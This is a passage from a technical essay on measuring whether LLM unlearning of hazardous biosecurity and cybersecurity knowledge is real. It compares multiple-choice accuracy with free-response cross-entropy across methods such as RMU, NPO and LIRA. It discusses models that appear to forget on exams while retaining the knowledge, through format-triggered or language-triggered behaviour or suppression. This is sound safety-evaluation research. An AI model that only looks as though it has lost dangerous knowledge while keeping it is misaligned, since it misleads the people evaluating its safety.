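Repeated sampling provides more evidence of collapse. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers to each question, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and estimated how often at least one of k answers would be right. For a model that guesses evenly among four letters, this is

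1 − 0.75^k

or 68% with four tries and 90% with eight. The NPO model stayed at 26% even with 128 tries, which suggests that it gave the same answer to a question almost every time. For an RMU model the figure rose with k, and Reisizadeh and colleagues interpret the rise as leaking knowledge. On a multiple-choice exam that conclusion needs a comparison with the guessing curve, because a model with no knowledge at all would rise steeply too.

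None of this proves that the collapsed models still know biology. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that their NPO model also wrote gibberish when asked open questions, and a model that can no longer answer general-knowledge questions may well have lost some biology too. Liao and colleagues argue that the knowledge survives, because their NPO model answered an English question about bacterial secretion systems with gibberish but responded to the same question in Spanish with fluent text. However, that text was an invented story about a woman's surgery and didn't answer the question. The Spanish response shows that the gibberish depended on the language of the prompt, as a triggered behavior would, but not that the model still knew the answer. The 26% exam score doesn't show this either, since a model with this habit would get the same score whether it knew everything or nothing.

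Reisizadeh and colleagues warn that a model may choose the wrong option and then reveal hazardous knowledge in its reasoning, so they also have a second language model judge its free responses.

### Asking the same question again

We might expect a model that knows an answer to stick to it. Gu and colleagues tested this by showing a model its earlier choice, presented as someone else's, and asking which answer it believed was correct. The original Zephyr-7B kept its choice 86.5% of the time. They then tested a version unlearned with both RMU and their own method, ReVa, which trains the model's internal representation of text it should forget to resemble its state when it refuses a question. That version kept its choice only 36% of the time and had an accuracy of 31%, a combination that looks like lost knowledge.

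But another of their experiments undermines this interpretation. When they applied ReVa without RMU, accuracy stayed at 65%, the same as in the original model, yet the model kept its choice only 31% of the time. It evidently still had the knowledge, even though its answers were even less stable. High consistency doesn't prove knowledge either, because a model that always answers A would keep its choice every time. Consistency measures how stable a model's answers are, and training can change that in either direction without affecting what the model knows.

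### Training the options to be equally likely

One unlearning method, DF-MCQ, trains a model to be uncertain on multiple-choice questions. Sun, Manakul and colleagues propose it in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (EMNLP 2025), where they argue that many methods only obscure knowledge. Such methods teach a model false or irrelevant statements about a person, which adds new material but leaves old facts that further questions can still elicit. DF-MCQ instead automatically generates multiple-choice questions about the person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. Its training penalty, KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two match.

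They argue that this is removal because a model with no information about a person should have no reason to prefer one option, and because DF-MCQ doesn't replace the true answer with a false one. On probing questions, the models' uncertainty rose to about the level of random choice, much higher than after obfuscation, and the models refused to answer more than 90% of the time.

DF-MCQ trains a model to give the answer options equal probability, so it avoids the crudest failure, a model that always answers A. But Easley and Farquhar's counterexample still applies with a small change. A model could learn to give each letter 25% whenever it sees lettered options. It would meet DF-MCQ's training goal perfectly and could still retain every fact about the person.

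A model can also give the options nearly equal probabilities and still rank the right one first. In the earlier example, the right letter had a raw score of 3 and the others 0. If training divided all the scores by 1,000, the right letter would get 25.06% and each of the others 24.98%. The model's measured uncertainty would be almost the same as that of a model that knew nothing about the subject, but its accuracy would be 100% because the right letter would still be the most probable. Researchers who train for equal probabilities therefore need to check accuracy as well, preferably with rotated options, in case a small but consistent preference remains.

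The refusals are better evidence than the equal probabilities, because they suggest that the training affected more than the choice of a letter and make it less likely that the model is reacting only to the question format. However, a model could still learn to respond to the person's name by refusing open questions and giving the options in closed questions equal probability, while keeping its knowledge of the person. Test questions that offer a choice of answers cannot rule this out, because they closely resemble the questions used in training. A more independent test would measure the probability the model assigns to a full, true statement about the person, with no options to even out and no opportunity to refuse.

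## What does cross-entropy on free-response answers add?

Free-response cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts the written answer to an open question, token by token. The prompt includes no answer options.

### How the score works

To calculate cross-entropy, the researcher feeds the model the question and notes the probability it gives to the first token of the reference answer. The researcher then supplies that token, even if the model would have chosen another, notes the probability of the second, and continues to the end. For an answer of T tokens,

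cross-entropy = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

Measuring cross-entropy doesn't require the model to write an answer, so there is nothing to grade. A cross-entropy of zero would mean that the model was certain of every token in the reference answer, and there is no upper limit.

SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer. Suppose the question is "Which port does SSH use by default?" and the reference answer is "It uses port 22." The table gives invented probabilities for a model before and after unlearning removes the port number.

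| Token | Probability before | −log p before | Probability after | −log p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| uses | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| port | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 22 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.40 | | 1.16 |

Forgetting affects one token in five and raises cross-entropy from 0.40 to 1.16. The word "uses" has a low probability because many other words could have come there, not because of anything to do with SSH.

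Cross-entropy is the length-corrected text score described earlier, with the opposite sign. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses that score to choose among the options in a mathematics exam. The free-response measure scores only the reference answer and compares the result with the same model's score before unlearning.

### What a rise in nats means

Cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Easley and Farquhar give neither a formula nor a unit. The conversions here assume that they used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as training software usually does.

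Raising e to the power of minus the cross-entropy gives a typical probability per token (the geometric mean). In the SSH example, it falls from 67% to 31%. A rise of x nats in cross-entropy divides this probability by e^x. The rise of 1.7 that Easley and Farquhar measured for RMU on cybersecurity therefore makes tokens about 5.5 times less likely on average, and the rise of 5.4 they measured for LIRA makes them about 220 times less likely. The change may be very uneven across tokens. In a five-token answer, one token that became 4,900 times less likely would produce the whole rise of 1.7 by itself.

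For scale, Easley and Farquhar stopped a training run if cross-entropy on the retain set went above 3, because by then the model's output was no longer fully coherent and might repeat a single word dozens of times. A model that spread its probability evenly over 256,000 tokens, roughly the size of Gemma 2's vocabulary, would score about 12.5.

Cross-entropy per token is hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu et al., 2024) reduces this problem by dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens. The problem does not arise when comparing a model before and after unlearning, because both versions split text the same way.

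Cross-entropy also registers changes that accuracy misses. In an earlier example, the probability of the right letter fell from 97% to 28% without changing accuracy, but the negative log probability would have risen by 1.24 nats. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared the per-byte score with the usual metric on a range of benchmarks, measuring the ratio of differences between models to random variation. The per-byte score had a higher ratio on most benchmarks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. Flat cross-entropy is therefore better evidence than flat accuracy that nothing has changed.

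### What a flat score shows

Easley and Farquhar's claim that a steady cross-entropy exposes superficial unlearning depends on a conditional:

If a model has lost knowledge that it was using to predict the answers, its cross-entropy on those answers will rise.

If cross-entropy on free-response answers has not risen, the model still has that knowledge. A rise does not show that the knowledge is gone, because cross-entropy also rises when a model starts producing gibberish or comes to favour different wording. The test can therefore show that unlearning failed but, like multiple-choice accuracy, it cannot show that unlearning succeeded.

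The conditional covers only knowledge that the model was using. If the original model had given "22" a probability of 2%, it would have had no advantage over an ignorant model to lose on that question, and its score would have stayed flat under any unlearning method. A flat score is evidence against a method only if the original model predicted the answers better than an ignorant model would.

The constant-answer model predicts written answers about cybersecurity as well as it did before it learned to answer A, so its cross-entropy doesn't change, which shows that it hasn't unlearned the subject. Measuring cross-entropy also detects the format-triggered model that the multiple-choice checks miss because it spreads its answers evenly over the letters.

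For the letter-biased model, "flat" has to mean a very small change in cross-entropy, not exactly zero. If training has added 5 to the raw score of "A" everywhere, the bias will also affect ordinary sentences, some of which begin with "A". Suppose "A" used to have a 1% chance of opening an answer. It now has a 60% chance, and every other opening is about 2.5 times less likely, which adds 0.9 nats to the loss on the first token of an answer that opens differently. If "A" was very unlikely at every later position, the average loss over 30 tokens rises by only 0.03 nats.

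Removing the options matters more here than using cross-entropy as the score. Easley and Farquhar mention that they could also calculate cross-entropy over the option letters. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) does something similar, in nats, to measure how well a model predicts which options people will choose on a knowledge test. But cross-entropy over the letters would make the constant-answer model look more ignorant than a model that guesses evenly. If the constant-answer model gives A a probability of 99.9% and each other letter 0.03%, it scores almost zero when A is right and about 8 when A is wrong, or 6 on average. A model that guesses evenly scores log 4, or 1.39.

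### Where the answers come from

WMDP has no open questions with written answers, so Easley and Farquhar made their own from its cybersecurity documents. They found that these documents were of poor quality. Many were text copies of GitHub pages, with at most three useful sentences among the menus and buttons.

They did most of the work with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google. It estimated the probability that each document had useful content, and they dropped those below 0.85. For each remaining document, Gemini filled in a structured form that made it plan, point to the relevant part of the document, and then write a question and an answer. This gave three to five pairs per document. In a second pass, Gemini removed pairs whose questions made no sense without the document, such as "What's the return value of this function?"

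The result is fairly clean, and each answer can be traced to a document, but it covers different facts from the multiple-choice exam. If accuracy falls and cross-entropy does not rise, part of the reason could be that the method removed the facts the exam tests but left those in Gemini's questions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) avoids this mismatch when it builds practice dialogues from WMDP's cybersecurity questions. It deletes the options, keeps the question unchanged, and uses the text of the right option as the answer. The same conversion could supply reference answers for cross-entropy, but some exam questions need their options, which is also a weakness of O'Brien and colleagues' cloze test.

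Easley and Farquhar also used their question-answer pairs to train every unlearning method. Gradient difference directly raises cross-entropy on the forget answers, so a large rise shows only that the training worked as designed, and a flat score would be a striking failure. LIRA's forget loss depends only on how the model represents the question, so any rise in cross-entropy on the answers is a less direct result of its training.

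Testing a model on the questions used for unlearning can also exaggerate how much it has forgotten. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found high error rates on those questions, but far lower ones on separate questions that reworded the same content. Forgetting was also greater on true/false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. A rise in cross-entropy on Gemini's answers is more convincing evidence of forgetting if it also appears on question-answer pairs that the method never trained on.

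### Raw text and graded answers

Researchers can also measure cross-entropy on ordinary documents about the subject. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to make it forget Korean. They measured forgetting by the model's cross-entropy on 500,000 tokens of held-out Korean documents. They also trained a reference model on the English half alone, which showed how badly a model predicts Korean when it has never learned any.

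Raw text suits that experiment because the model was meant to forget Korean itself, and every Korean token tests that. But for cybersecurity, much of the score on the WMDP documents would depend on how well the model predicts GitHub's menus, and much of the rest on ordinary English. A question narrows down what should come next, so more of the score depends on the content of the answer. Raw text might also miss the effect of LIRA, because LIRA acts on requests and the documents contain none.

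A third approach is to grade an answer the model writes itself. Fan and colleagues do this for the WMDP biology questions with an entailment score, which measures whether the unlearned model's answer is factually consistent with the original model's. They include a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model answers in a suitable style. Models unlearned with RMU and NPO could have the same multiple-choice accuracy and very different entailment scores. But the score uses the original model's answer as its standard, so an unlearned model that stopped repeating one of the original's mistakes would appear to have forgotten something.

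Graded answers measure what a user would get from the model, and they allow for different wording, which cross-entropy does not. But a model that refuses or writes gibberish gets a low grade whatever it knows. Cross-entropy depends less on whether the model would answer. A model trained to refuse may give the first token of the reference answer a very low probability, but it may still predict the rest well once the researcher supplies that token.

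*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tested how well such measures detect knowledge by checking whether each could separate 30 models trained with the forget data from 30 trained without it. The probability of the reference answer correctly ranked pairs of models, one from each group, 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ROUGE, which counts the words that a generated answer shares with the reference, was correct 72% of the time. When the test used paraphrased answers, the figure for probability fell to 71%, a sign of how much this measure depends on wording.

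An 82% success rate is too low to tell from a single model's score whether the model has seen the data. Easley and Farquhar's comparison is easier because they compare the same model before and after unlearning, so most of the other ways two models might differ are absent.

### Why accuracy and cross-entropy need not move together

It seems natural to expect that as a model gets worse at predicting right answers, it will pick fewer of them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why this can fail. They wanted to know why exam scores are so hard to forecast as models grow, when the average loss in training is easy to forecast. For a single question, they traced the calculation from one to the other:

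1. Start with the negative log probability of the correct option, L.
2. Convert it to a probability, p(correct) = e^(−L).
3. Divide by the total for all the options, p(correct) / Σ p(option), to get the correct option's share.
4. Count the question as right if the correct option has the largest share, and as wrong otherwise.

Cross-entropy uses only the first step. The second step loses no information. The third brings in the probabilities of the wrong options, which L does not measure, and the fourth discards how much more probable the top option is than the others.

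In their example, the correct option on a four-option question has a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all falls on one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly. The table adds a case in which every option becomes 100 times less likely, as might happen if a model started to assign most of its probability to gibberish.

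| Case | Correct option | Wrong options | −log p of correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong options level | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.92 | Right |
| One strong wrong option | 0.4 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.92 | Wrong |
| All options less likely | 0.004 | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 5.52 | Right |

The model answers correctly in the first and third cases but not in the second. Cross-entropy is the same in the first two cases and 4.6 nats higher in the third. With four options, the model always answers correctly if the correct option has more than half of the total probability on those options, and always answers incorrectly if it has less than a quarter. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

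Schaeffer and colleagues then tested this effect in five families of models on a dozen benchmarks, measuring how closely the score on each question followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, which consists of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. After the third step, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the fourth step weakened the correlation further. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

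A larger exam does not remove the problem, because shifts in probability between wrong options do not cancel out across questions. The effect of each shift on accuracy depends on whether either option was almost as probable as the correct one.

Later work shows that the two measures can nevertheless stay close together in ordinary training. Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models on the same mixture of data and plotted accuracy against loss on the correct answer, using about 1,400 points from different stages of training. On each benchmark the points fell close to a single S-shaped curve,

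accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

where L is the loss and the other letters are constants fitted to the benchmark. By first forecasting the loss and then reading accuracy off the curve, they predicted the scores of two much larger models to within two points on four of eight benchmarks. They also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account, which ought to help if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause. On MMLU it made the forecast for the smaller of the two models much worse, with an error of 18.3% instead of 1.3%, though it did better on some other benchmarks.

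The two findings are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at single questions, and Bhagia and colleagues at averages over whole benchmarks, for models that differed only in size and length of training. In such models, the probabilities of the wrong options apparently change in a regular way. There is no reason to expect the same regularity after unlearning, which directly targets the forget answers. The constant-answer model chooses the correct letter no more often than a model that never learned the subject, but its loss is as low as that of a model that did.

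Even in ordinary training, the link between a model's probabilities and its accuracy varies with the data. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that a model's more probable answers were nearly always the more accurate ones on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but that the strength and even the direction of the link differed on other datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text and tested which scores from small models best predicted which larger models would do best. Scores that penalised probability on wrong answers behaved much like accuracy as the models grew. The plain probability of the correct answer was often a better guide than accuracy in small models, but accuracy tended to overtake it near full size. They also suggest that a high total probability for all the options, right and wrong, may show that a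 model has been exposed to the subject before. Cross-entropy may likewise partly reflect familiarity with how people write about a subject.

In Easley and Farquhar's experiments, accuracy is calculated from the probability of a letter and cross-entropy from the probability of a free-response answer. Only the letter's probability depends on the options, a difference that *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes. A model can be good at answering by letter and bad at free response, or the reverse, without any unlearning. Bhagia and colleagues note that models can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters, although scoring by text shows steady progress in much smaller ones. A small model can therefore score at chance on a lettered exam about a subject it has already begun to learn.

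## What happens when both measures are applied to the same models?

Easley and Farquhar measured multiple-choice accuracy and cross-entropy on free-response answers for the same models after unlearning with LIRA, gradient difference and RMU. The two measures often gave different results. Gradient difference greatly raised cross-entropy on cybersecurity answers but barely lowered accuracy. RMU lowered Gemma's accuracy slightly more than LIRA did but raised its cross-entropy much less.

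### The experiments

The researchers ran the cybersecurity experiment on two open chat models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B. They measured accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity exam and cross-entropy on the question-answer pairs that Gemini wrote, with pairs about general computing as the retain set. For TOFU, they taught Gemma about all 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget 20 and remember the other 180.

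Training with LIRA stopped when exam accuracy fell below 38% on WMDP or 18% on TOFU. Training with gradient difference or RMU could continue until cross-entropy on the retain set passed 3.0 on WMDP or 3.5 on TOFU. Each result is an average of at least three runs, which differed only in the order of the training data. The table gives the change caused by unlearning, in percentage points for accuracy and nats for cross-entropy.

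| Model and task | Method | Forget accuracy | Forget cross-entropy | Retain cross-entropy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, cybersecurity | LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| | RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| LLaMA, cybersecurity | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
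| | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, TOFU | LIRA | −19.8 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.3 | +29.8 | +4.6 | +0.9 |
| | RMU | −21.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Gemma scored 58% on the cybersecurity exam before unlearning and finished at about 37% with LIRA, 57% with gradient difference and 34% with RMU. Gemma's three MMLU changes are identical in the two experiments, even though the models trained on different material. This may be a copying error, but it does not affect the forget results.

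### Gradient difference: high cross-entropy, intact accuracy

A rise of 35.5 nats makes each token of the forget answers more than a quadrillion times less likely on average. Guessing evenly among all the tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a cross-entropy of only about 12.5 nats, so the rise is far larger than lost knowledge alone would produce. Yet the model's exam accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Gradient difference trained the model to give written-out answers a low probability, which did not have to change how it ranked the four answer letters.

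The two measures also diverge for LLaMA, on a smaller scale. Its cross-entropy rose by 5.2 nats under gradient difference, almost exactly as much as Gemma's did under LIRA, but its accuracy fell by 1.4 points, compared with 21.2 for Gemma. A rise of about five nats can therefore accompany a large fall in accuracy or almost none.

The exam scores also did not reflect damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. After unlearning with gradient difference, the tokens in Gemma's answers were about seven times less likely for general computing and about 100 times less likely for the 180 retained authors. MMLU accuracy rose by 0.9 points in both cases. MMLU covers many subjects, so its overall score could fail to reflect damage confined to one of them, but *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* found a similar pattern when it tested retained knowledge in several formats.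 Models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on fill-in-the-blank questions.

How gradient difference affects accuracy depends on how researchers run it. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used it on Zephyr-7B and lowered accuracy from 44% to 29% on cybersecurity and from 64% to 28% on biology. They used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, and MMLU accuracy fell by seven points. Easley and Farquhar's result shows that cross-entropy can rise enormously before accuracy falls. But they stopped their runs when answers about closely related knowledge deteriorated, so more training might have lowered the exam score too, while causing more damage.

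### RMU and LIRA: the ranking depends on the measure

On Gemma, RMU did better than LIRA on multiple-choice accuracy but worse on cross-entropy. It lowered accuracy by 2.8 points more than LIRA on WMDP and 1.8 points more on TOFU, but LIRA raised cross-entropy about three times as much as RMU on WMDP and twice as much on TOFU. On LLaMA, LIRA did better on both measures and raised cross-entropy nearly nine times as much as RMU.

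RMU's lower accuracy is weak evidence that it makes models forget more. LIRA's runs ended soon after the score dropped below the threshold, and a lower threshold might have erased the difference. There were also few runs. With three, the 90% confidence intervals that Easley and Farquhar draw on their graphs extend about 1.7 standard deviations on either side of the average. The difference in cross-entropy is much larger and has the same direction in all three comparisons.

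The researchers expected TOFU to suit RMU. The 20 authors to forget were chosen at random and have nothing in common, so LIRA's classifier has to memorise them one by one, whereas RMU changes earlier layers and could learn to recognise their names. RMU raised cross-entropy by 2.4 nats on TOFU, compared with 1.7 on WMDP, but LIRA raised it by almost the same amount on both tasks, and still by more than twice as much as RMU.

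Even RMU's smallest rise, 1.2 nats, makes the answer tokens about three times less likely. None of the nine results has a flat cross-entropy, which is Easley and Farquhar's condition for calling unlearning superficial. In practice, they use the measure to compare how far each method goes, noting that RMU raised cross-entropy substantially less than LIRA did. Their argument about flat scores does not justify this comparison, because it does not imply that a larger rise means more forgetting. If a larger rise did mean more forgetting, gradient difference would be by far the best method on Gemma.

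They avoid that conclusion by giving accuracy priority. Their tables print the best results in bold, and on Gemma's cybersecurity test the bold cross-entropy figure is LIRA's +5.4, not gradient difference's +35.5. According to a note to another table, a method that makes negligible progress on the main measure, accuracy, cannot win on the others. This is sensible, since a model that still passes the multiple-choice test has kept the knowledge.

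### How selection affects the results

A LIRA run that starts at 58% and stops below 38% must fall by more than 20 points, so the reported 21.2-point fall is weak evidence of how far LIRA can lower accuracy. Scores also fluctuate during training, so a run that stops at the first score below the threshold may have stopped during a temporary dip. Easley and Farquhar notice a related effect in their graphs, where LIRA seems to forget rapidly at the end. This is because earlier points average runs that are temporarily doing well with runs that are doing badly, while at the final point every run is doing well by definition.

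The 38% threshold was also close to the result the researchers hoped for. They estimate that a perfectly targeted method would leave Gemma with between 30% and 37% accuracy, because some of the exam questions are harmless, and the abstract describes LIRA's result as "optimal forgetting". Any method that could get below 38% and then stopped would have finished near that range. The experiment does establish that LIRA can get near it without raising cross-entropy on closely related material, which gradient difference failed to do.

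For LIRA, cross-entropy is better evidence than accuracy because the stopping rule did not use cross-entropy. For gradient difference, accuracy is more informative, since the method directly trains the model to have a high cross-entropy on forget answers. RMU trains on neither measure, but it is unclear what ended its runs. Its retain cross-entropy did not rise, so the runs in the table cannot have stopped because they passed the limit of 3.0. Easley and Farquhar mention early success as another reason to stop a run. If they stopped RMU because its accuracy was low enough, then selection affected RMU's accuracy as well as LIRA's.

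If accuracy on TOFU finished below 18% after falling by 19.8 points, Gemma must have scored under 38% before unlearning, even though it had just trained on the authors. Chance on six-option questions is 17%. The exam therefore measured only part of what the model had learned, and a small part of that knowledge could remain without raising the score clearly above chance.

None of the comparisons includes the cross-entropy of a model that never learned the subject. Easley and Farquhar tested Gemma before it was trained on TOFU's authors, but they do not report how well it predicted the written answers. A better reference would be a model trained only on the 180 retained authors, as in the original TOFU study. Without a reference, nobody can tell how a rise of 5.3 nats compares with the rise that ignorance would cause. Ling and colleagues do make this kind of comparison for biology, using O'Brien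 and colleagues' filtered model as the one that never learned the subject, but only for answers to harmless questions.

### Exam scores and open answers in a twelve-method comparison

Fan and colleagues used twelve methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn biology, with papers on biosecurity as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They then had each model write short answers to questions from WMDP. In the revised version of their study, the entailment score is the share of these answers that another language model judged to imply the correct answer. The original model scored 0.70.

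Methods related to gradient ascent scored almost zero, with 0.03 for gradient difference and 0.02 for NPO. RMU scored 0.16. Among the methods that teach refusal, ELM scored 0.38 and DPO 0.24. A larger judge of the same type and a general chatbot gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on one judge. The exam put the three families of methods in roughly the same order, with gradient-ascent methods generally lowest and refusal methods highest.

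The formats disagree about NPO and RMU. Fan and colleagues repeated this comparison on Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters.

| | NPO, Llama 3 8B | RMU, Llama 3 8B | NPO, Qwen2.5 14B | RMU, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy | 28% | 27% | 36% | 32% |
| Correct open answers | 2% | 16% | 28% | 34% |
| MMLU accuracy | 46% | 60% | 72% | 76% |

On Llama, RMU and NPO score the same on the multiple-choice exam, but the RMU model gives eight times as many correct free-response answers as the NPO model. On Qwen, RMU looks better on the exam, but NPO looks better on the free-response answers.

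NPO's low score on open questions does not show that it removed more knowledge of biology. The NPO version of Llama answered one question by repeating the string "@nate". The NPO version of Qwen solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, while the RMU version solved 90%. Models this damaged would fail many open questions even if they had kept their knowledge of biology. Fan and colleagues say the NPO models keep multiple-choice ability comparable to that of the RMU models. This fits Qwen but not Llama, where the gap on MMLU is 14 points.

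They also looked at the raw scores of the option letters. NPO pushed all four scores down to similarly low values, whereas RMU left them closer to their values in the original model but changed their order. Either change can lower accuracy to chance, but the two should affect cross-entropy very differently. Like Easley and Farquhar, Fan and colleagues call a fall in accuracy necessary but not sufficient for unlearning.

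However, their open questions may still have included the answer options. In the example they print, the original model's reply begins with the letter B and repeats option B word for word, which suggests that the prompt showed the options at least in that case. A model could then recognise an answer that it could not have produced unaided.

The scoring method also affects measured accuracy. When Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models, accuracy returned to its original level when they scored by letter, but not when they scored by the text of the options. They found the same split with the Enhanced GCG attack. Scoring alone could explain some of the disagreement between Easley and Farquhar's two measures.

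A multiple-choice exam can also miss damage caused by refusal training. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested four methods on the same knowledge in several question formats and found that their apparent success varied greatly with the format. Two of the methods, including DPO, hardly affected MMLU scores but significantly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where models write their own answers to factual questions. The models sometimes refused questions unrelated to the forget set. Fan and colleagues found that DPO left performance on open-ended tasks close to the original model's, but they tested school mathematics and instruction-following, which depend less on recalling facts.

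### Likelihood and accuracy on harmless questions

Ling and colleagues measured likelihood, accuracy and writing quality on the same kinds of questions. They wanted to know whether unlearning dangerous material worsens harmless answers when something in the prompt resembles that material. Their method, RA², is related to RMU, but it moves the representation of forget text towards nearby representations of ordinary text, whereas RMU pushes it in a random direction.

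One modified version of MMLU replaces an option in a harmless question with a term from the subject to be unlearned, such as "SARS-CoV-2" as a possible definition of a keloid, a kind of scar. The other puts a complete WMDP question before a harmless one. Neither change affects the right answer to the harmless question.

For 500 questions of each kind, the researchers calculated the probability of the complete correct answer, including its letter. They report perplexity per word, which is e raised to the cross-entropy per word, so taking the natural logarithm of their figures gives the cross-entropy in nats per word. The accuracy figures are averages over ten runs on Zephyr-7B.

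| Method | Replaced option: accuracy | Replaced option: nats per word | After a WMDP question: accuracy | After a WMDP question: nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1% | 0.5 | 55.9% | 1.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.2% | 56.5 | 25.6% | 61.3 |
| Gradient difference | 47.3% | 87.3 | 27.1% | 98.3 |
| RMU | 52.6% | 1.1 | 29.5% | 1.9 |
| RA² | 56.9% | 1.1 | 42.2% | 1.4 |

With a replaced option, gradient difference leaves accuracy at 47%, far above chance, although cross-entropy has risen by 87 nats per word. When Ling and colleagues asked the resulting model to write its answers, all 500 were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. A model can therefore lose the ability to write any usable answer and still choose the right letter nearly half the time. Accuracy after gradient difference also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of almost seven percentage points.

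RMU shows the opposite pattern when a WMDP question comes first. Its accuracy falls from 56% to 30%, but its cross-entropy rises by only half a nat per word. The model evidently still has the knowledge, because its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions is 56.5%, less than two points below the original model's. The pattern is even clearer for RA², whose accuracy falls by 13.7 points after a WMDP question while its cross-entropy is unchanged to two decimal places.

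These results support Easley and Farquhar's claim about flat cross-entropy. Accuracy fell, cross-entropy barely changed, and a separate test confirmed that the models had kept most of the knowledge. The support is limited because the prompts apparently showed the answer options. Once the researcher supplies the first words of the right option, the model can predict much of the rest by copying, so cross-entropy may be less sensitive to lost knowledge here than on a question asked without options.

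Ling and colleagues also measured how much of the original model's wording reappeared in the written answers of the unlearned models. On questions about the knowledge to be removed, the share was 21% after gradient difference, 15% after RMU and 12% after RA². On questions about knowledge to be kept, it was 33%, 56% and 57%, respectively. By this measure, gradient difference removed less of the targeted knowledge than the other two methods did, and it also removed more of the knowledge it should have kept.

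### The four combinations

Accuracy can fall or stay up, and cross-entropy can rise or stay flat. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Cross-entropy rises | Cross-entropy stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | LIRA on cybersecurity, Gemma: −21.2 points, +5.4 nats | The constant-answer model (constructed); RA² on harmless questions after a WMDP question: −13.7 points, no change in nats |
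| Accuracy stays up | Gradient difference on cybersecurity, Gemma: −1.1 points, +35.5 nats | LIRA on knowledge to keep, Gemma: +0.1 points on MMLU, no change in nats on computing answers |

If neither measure changes, the model has probably kept the knowledge. Researchers hope for this result on the retain set, but on the forget set it means the method has failed.

If cross-entropy rises and accuracy stays up, the method has also failed, because the model can still recognise the right answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports a similar case with RMU on GPT-2, a small, old language model. Perplexity had risen by more than a fifth before accuracy on the forget set dropped below 99%. That study, however, uses perplexity to measure the unwanted side effects of unlearning, so it should stay low.

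If accuracy falls and cross-entropy stays flat, Easley and Farquhar would call the unlearning superficial. In *Compared to What?*, models built to suppress facts had an accuracy of 15% or less on the forget set, with little increase in perplexity. NPO and gradient difference lowered Qwen3's accuracy that far only after its perplexity had risen by 23% to 40%. Suppression raised perplexity less than these unlearning methods did, so low accuracy with little other change is a reason to suspect suppression.

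RMU is hard to classify in the table because its cross-entropy rises of 1.2 to 2.4 nats are neither negligible nor close to LIRA's, and Easley and Farquhar do not say how large a rise must be to count as unlearning.

A model passes both tests if its accuracy falls and its cross-entropy rises, but a model that had broken down completely would also pass. Zephyr-7B broke down under gradient ascent, and in Ling and colleagues' test it produced no usable answers even to harmless questions. Unlike gradient ascent, LIRA preserves performance on the retain set, so measures on that set are needed to tell the two apart.

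The same problem arises with models that have a favourite letter. The NPO model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested nearly always chose the added option E, while their RMU model chose it 62.5% of the time and spread its other choices almost evenly over A to D. The NPO model also wrote gibberish, so its cross-entropy on written answers had probably risen. Easley and Farquhar's second test would expose a model that had only learned to answer A, but a real model could easily pass it if its favourite letter came from damage that unlearning had done to its language.

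## When does cross-entropy mislead?

Cross-entropy on free-response answers can rise sharply even when a model has lost none of the facts, because the model may only have become more likely to word its answers differently. It can also stay nearly flat when the model has lost the facts, because most of the words in an answer depend little on those facts.

### A rise with nothing forgotten

Suppose unlearning moves most of a model's probability to one meaningless token, such as a stray symbol that never appears in a reference answer. At each step the model keeps a share d of its old distribution, so for every other token

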